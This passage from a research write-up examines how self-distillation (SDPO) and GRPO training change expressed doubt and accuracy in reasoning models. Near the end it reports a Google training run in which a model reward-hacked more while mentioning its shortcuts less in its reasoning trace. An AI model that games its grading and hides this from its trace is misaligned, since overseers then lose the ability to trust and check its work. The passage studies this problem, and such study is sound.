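| AIME 2025 | 37.9% | 40.0% | 12.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.1% | 87.7% | 57.0% |
| MATH500 | 92.2% | 90.9% | 65.5% |

An outcome reward would score the two sets equally, but training on one left the model about as accurate as before, while training on the other cut its AIME 2024 score by more than half. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to imitating a style that relies on a solution the model won't have at test time.

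The sets differ in length as well as in how much doubt they express. The guided responses are a sixth as long, so they contain less working, and some of their steps may be guesses that were safe only because the solution was available. A model that learns to leave out that working would lose accuracy even if it kept writing "maybe".

A companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), removes the solution from the comparison. It told five models to reason without expressing doubt, then fine-tuned each model on 800 correct responses it had produced this way. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024.

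| Model | Before training | After training without doubt | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.7% | 3.3% | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 16.7% | 10.0% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 50.0% | 30.0% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 80.0% | 43.3% | 46% |

All five models got worse on the 30-problem test. The first three each solved only two to four fewer problems, but the 32B model went from 24 correct answers to 13, which is hard to attribute to chance.

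The companion paper describes the training responses as differing from the model's natural reasoning only in the absence of doubt. That seems too strong. Telling a model not to express doubt probably also makes it check less and write less, and keeping only its correct responses favours problems that need little checking.

### SDPO compared with GRPO

In these fine-tuning experiments, the model imitated finished responses. SDPO instead scores what the student writes. Kim and colleagues compared SDPO with GRPO by training models on DAPO-Math-17k, which has about 14,000 distinct mathematics problems, and testing them on competition problems that were not in the training set.

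GRPO raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy from 54.7% to 56.0% on AIME 2024 and from 89.3% to 91.1% on AMC 2023. It also slightly increased the number of doubt words. SDPO with the full solution made the model's responses much shorter and lowered accuracy by about 40% on AIME 2024 and 15% on AMC 2023. These are almost certainly relative losses, which would leave the model at about 32% and 76%. Removing the trace from the teacher's solution made these losses smaller, but accuracy stayed below its starting level.

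With thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B lost 45.9% of its accuracy on AIME 2024 after SDPO, and Qwen3-8B lost 12.1%. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, from a different model family, also ended less accurate than it started. With thinking mode off, SDPO improved Qwen3-8B from 67% to 73% on AMC 2023 with responses about half as long, but its AIME 2024 accuracy fell from 25% to 23%. GRPO lengthened that model's responses, added doubt words and produced much larger accuracy gains on both tests.

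The SDPO runs used a learning rate ten times that of the GRPO runs, which might have explained the damage. Lowering it to the same rate slowed the decline, but the model ended up reasoning in the same way. Two other changes are more informative:

- Updating the teacher along with the student made the losses worse. As the student becomes more confident, so does the teacher, and its predictions then push the student further. The main experiments avoided this by keeping the teacher fixed.
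- Telling the teacher to reason in full and include as much uncertainty as possible helped only slightly. With that instruction, the model wrote 31.4 doubt words per response with the solution in view, compared with 8.8 without it and 182.5 when it worked unaided.

Kim and colleagues also measured how much the teacher's and student's predictions differ on individual tokens. The average divergence across common tokens was 0.076. It was 0.516 for one form of "Hmm", nearly seven times as high, and at least 1.9 times the average for every doubt word they list. Divergence alone doesn't show which model gave these words the lower probability, but their falling counts suggest that it was usually the teacher.

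Another of their comparisons is weaker. They report that SDPO changed the frequency of doubt words, measured in uses per response, 30 to 40 times as much as that of the average word. But most words are rare. If every response became half as long with no change in style, a word used 20 times per response would lose ten uses, while a word used once in ten responses would lose almost none.

Later work casts doubt on whether the solution is the main influence on the student, whether performance improves or declines. On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), a method related to SDPO, reportedly improved performance in mathematics with thinking mode on for the teacher and off for the student. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found that teachers in this arrangement improved 4- and 8-billion-parameter students whether or not the teachers had the solution. The students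 seem to improve by picking up the longer, more tentative style of thinking mode. When Kim and colleagues tried this arrangement on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy rose at first and then steadily declined. With thinking mode on for both teacher and student, it declined from the start.

*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) retested SDPO and OPSD on programming, science, tool use and mathematics. Most of the reported gains were explained by overfitting or the transfer of existing reasoning habits, and the gains did not consistently carry over to unseen problems. The self-distillation updates were also only weakly aligned with updates that directly raise the expected reward. The checking example would predict this weak alignment, because the teacher's preferences depend on the solution, unlike a step's value to the student.

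One result fits Kim and colleagues' explanation less well. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gave the teacher the answer alone, the full solution, or an unrelated problem with its solution, and OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse in every condition tested. If a teacher with no relevant context also does harm, some of the harm must come from another part of the training. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) nevertheless tries to reduce the harm by giving the teacher an outline of the problem's structure instead of the complete solution.

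### A penalty on the words themselves

SDPO changes the whole response, so its results can't show whether losing the doubt words caused the lower accuracy. Kim and colleagues therefore left the solution out and penalised the words directly during GRPO. Each token kept its usual advantage A unless it was one of the ten doubt words, which received

min(A, −0.5)

In the group of four rollouts on the 24 puzzle, the correct rollout had an advantage of +1.73. A "wait" in that rollout would now get −0.5, while the tokens around it would keep +1.73. In the three failed rollouts, "wait" would keep its −0.58. Expressing doubt would therefore always get negative credit, even when it led the model to the right answer.

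DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote shorter responses under this penalty, and its accuracy fell, though by less than under SDPO. Kim and colleagues suggest that the drop was smaller because the ten words don't cover every way of expressing doubt, so the model could still use others. The teacher in SDPO can discourage any phrasing of doubt, as well as the detours that follow it.

This is the best evidence in either paper that punishing expressed doubt lowers accuracy, because the rest of the GRPO objective stayed the same. But "alternatively" introduces a new approach and "check" often begins a verification, so the penalty also punished leaving dead ends and testing answers. A control run with the same penalty on ten equally common words unrelated to doubt would show how much of the lost accuracy comes just from overriding the reward at many positions.

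The result seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that penalizing words such as "alternatively" raised accuracy. But their penalty applied only early in each line of reasoning and involved no training. It delayed a change of approach, whereas training with the negative advantage changed the model itself and discouraged doubt everywhere. A model may well benefit from delaying its doubts while still needing to express them.

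### Where less doubt did no harm

The original SDPO experiments had the opposite result. On questions in chemistry and other sciences, tool use and programming, SDPO was more accurate than GRPO, with shorter responses and fewer doubt words. Kim and colleagues attribute the conflicting results to differences in how varied the problems are. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and its test questions are of the same six types. A model that has practised one type hundreds of times has little need to consider alternatives. The programming set has 131 problems, and the evaluation uses the same problems with additional hidden tests.

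They tested this explanation by training Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high training scores and shortened responses by up to a factor of eight. With 512, its training score fell behind GRPO's.

On unseen problems from AIME 2024 and MATH500, SDPO reduced accuracy most when the training set was smallest, and even with the full set the model stayed below its starting accuracy. GRPO's results on these problems improved as the training set grew, and its responses became longer. GRPO also tended to add more doubt words with larger training sets, while SDPO removed the most doubt words with the smallest set.

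With small training sets, the model therefore succeeded on problems it had practised. Some of this success could be memorisation, since a model that repeatedly sees the same few problems can learn their answers without searching. The experiment also varied the number of problems but not the number of problem types. Comparing training on 512 problems of one type with training on 512 problems of many types would separate the two effects.

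A model can also express more doubt than it needs. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-8B used more doubt words than any other model setting in the comparison. GRPO reduced them while accuracy on unseen problems stayed largely stable, so some of the doubt was evidently unnecessary. SDPO removed more, and accuracy fell. An outcome reward can lead to a suitable amount of doubt because it reduces doubt only when the shorter responses still succeed. Length penalties also encourage shorter text, but a penalty based only on length doesn't distinguish useful checks from repeated ones.

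### Do the words do the work?

Doubt words might help by causing the model to re-examine its work, or they might appear where it was about to do so anyway. They do mark points where the model is uncertain. In unaided responses by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, entropy at doubt words averaged 1.34, about 3.5 times the average over all tokens.

The companion paper tests whether adding the words changes the outcome. Kim and colleagues took wrong responses by Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, two models that rarely question their own work, and cut each response at 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length. The models then continued four times from each cut, either directly or after a short phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" The phrases rescued around 15% of the wrong responses. They made the most difference after a cut at 90%, where continuations without a phrase almost never recovered. "Hmm, I'm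 not sure this is right" also worked, although it neither identifies an error nor asks for a check.

So the words themselves can provide some of the benefit. But the experiment had no neutral phrase for comparison, and near the end of a response almost any sentence that delays the final answer might help. It also used only wrong responses, where doubt can do little harm. If a response was heading for the right answer, the same phrase could cause the model to abandon that answer.

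That risk matters because most spontaneous doubt is misplaced. The companion paper separates corrections that follow a visible contradiction from those that begin with doubt alone. Doubt alone prompted 22% to 35% of corrections in four reasoning models. On average, only 24.4% of these came when the reasoning was wrong, ranging from 15.8% for Qwen3-14B to 37.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Kim and colleagues argue that an unreliable warning is still useful for errors that produce no contradiction. Their argument is reasonable if a false alarm adds only a few tokens, but less so if it leads the model away from a good line of reasoning.

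Another experiment blocked the doubt words while two larger models generated text, with no additional training. Accuracy fell by around 10%, and the models sometimes expressed the same doubt in other words. The particular words are therefore replaceable, but the model needs some way to question a step and then act on the answer.

The companion paper gives a mathematical argument for why writing the doubt down should help. Let H₀ be the initial uncertainty about the answer and η the level at which the model is sure enough. Suppose that at each step above that level the model writes a doubt word with probability at least ρ, and that each such word reduces the uncertainty by at least δ. Then

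expected number of steps ≤ (H₀ − η) ÷ (ρδ)

If uncertainty starts at 3 bits, the target is 0.5 bits, and a doubt word every 100 tokens reduces uncertainty by 0.1 bits, the bound is 2.5 ÷ 0.001 = 2,500 tokens. The result holds even if the model never meets a visible contradiction. But it assumes that each doubt word reduces uncertainty, which is most of what has to be shown. Because only a small share of doubts are justified, that assumption is doubtful for any single word.

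Kim and colleagues also argue that uncertainty has no effect on later text until the model writes it down. This is an overstatement, because a language model can use its internal states from earlier tokens when it computes each new one. The model that Cui and Ye studied reverses its choice of answer without writing anything.

Adding expressions of doubt doesn't reliably improve a model either. The companion paper fine-tuned several models on 800 traces from stronger reasoning models, in which "wait" appeared 77 times per response on average. Qwen2.5-7B and two Qwen3 base models improved, by a factor of up to 2.6 on AIME 2024, while others got substantially worse. The models that improved gave the doubt words a reasonable probability before training. The traces also contained the checks and new approaches that followed those words, so the improvement can't be credited to the words alone.

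### What a reader of the trace loses

People read reasoning traces to judge whether to trust an answer and whether the model solved the task honestly. Expressed doubt helps them decide whether to trust the answer by drawing attention to steps that may need checking. Training can remove this help by making the model overconfident or by teaching it to leave its doubts out of the trace.

An example from Kim and colleagues illustrates the first problem. The task is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits so that the two numbers read across add up to 999 and the three numbers read down add up to 99. The row condition means each column's two digits add up to 9. The column condition then means the top row's digits add up to 8, which leaves 45 grids.

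The model trained with GRPO finds both constraints, rechecks them several times and answers 45. The model trained with SDPO also works out that the top row must add up to 8, but then doesn't apply this constraint, multiplies 10 × 10 × 10 and counts all 1,000 grids as valid. Very little in the wording shows that the second answer is worse.

SDPO changed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's certainty as well as its wording. The model became more certain of each next token, with average entropy per token falling from 0.378 to 0.248, but it was less often right. GRPO raised entropy to 0.401. Part of the fall under SDPO may reflect style, since direct writing is more predictable. For Qwen3-8B with thinking mode off, entropy barely changed, from 0.100 before SDPO to 0.099 after.

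The measured drop in doubt also depends on the counting method. GPT-5.4 counted 21.4 expressions of uncertainty per response before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO. These changes match the direction of the word counts, but the starting figure is far below the roughly 180 doubt words that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B writes per response. GPT-5.4 may have counted nearby doubt words as one expression or missed many in long traces.

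The second problem, leaving things out, appeared in a small training run at Google. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the account from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was not part of any production model, and it put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Google looked for signs of reward hacking, which means exploiting a weakness in the grading instead of doing the task as intended.

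During training, words about such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the pressure on the written reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at a roughly constant rate, so that pressure probably caused the drop in mentions.

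If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone relying on the trace would therefore have missed most of the increase.

Penalising the word "wait" creates the same incentive as Google's run, although that run concerned shortcuts rather than doubt. The model can avoid the penalty by making fewer mistakes or by no longer mentioning them. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* offers a way to anticipate the second response, by sorting rewards on a trace according to whether they conflict with the reasoning the task requires. When the task was to track coin flips, a conflicting length penalty pushed the model into abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with certainty. In *A Summary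 of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), Google DeepMind's alignment team describes a framework with a similar purpose, for deciding when developers can train on a trace without making it much harder to read.

By that test, a penalty on doubt conflicts with solving hard problems, where the model needs to question its work, much more than with solving routine ones. It could also undermine methods that use expressed doubt to assign credit. He and colleagues use a judge to find admissions of error in correct rollouts, and MRT divides a trace at words such as "Wait". If training removes such language, the judge will find fewer mistakes to penalise and MRT will have fewer points at which to measure progress.
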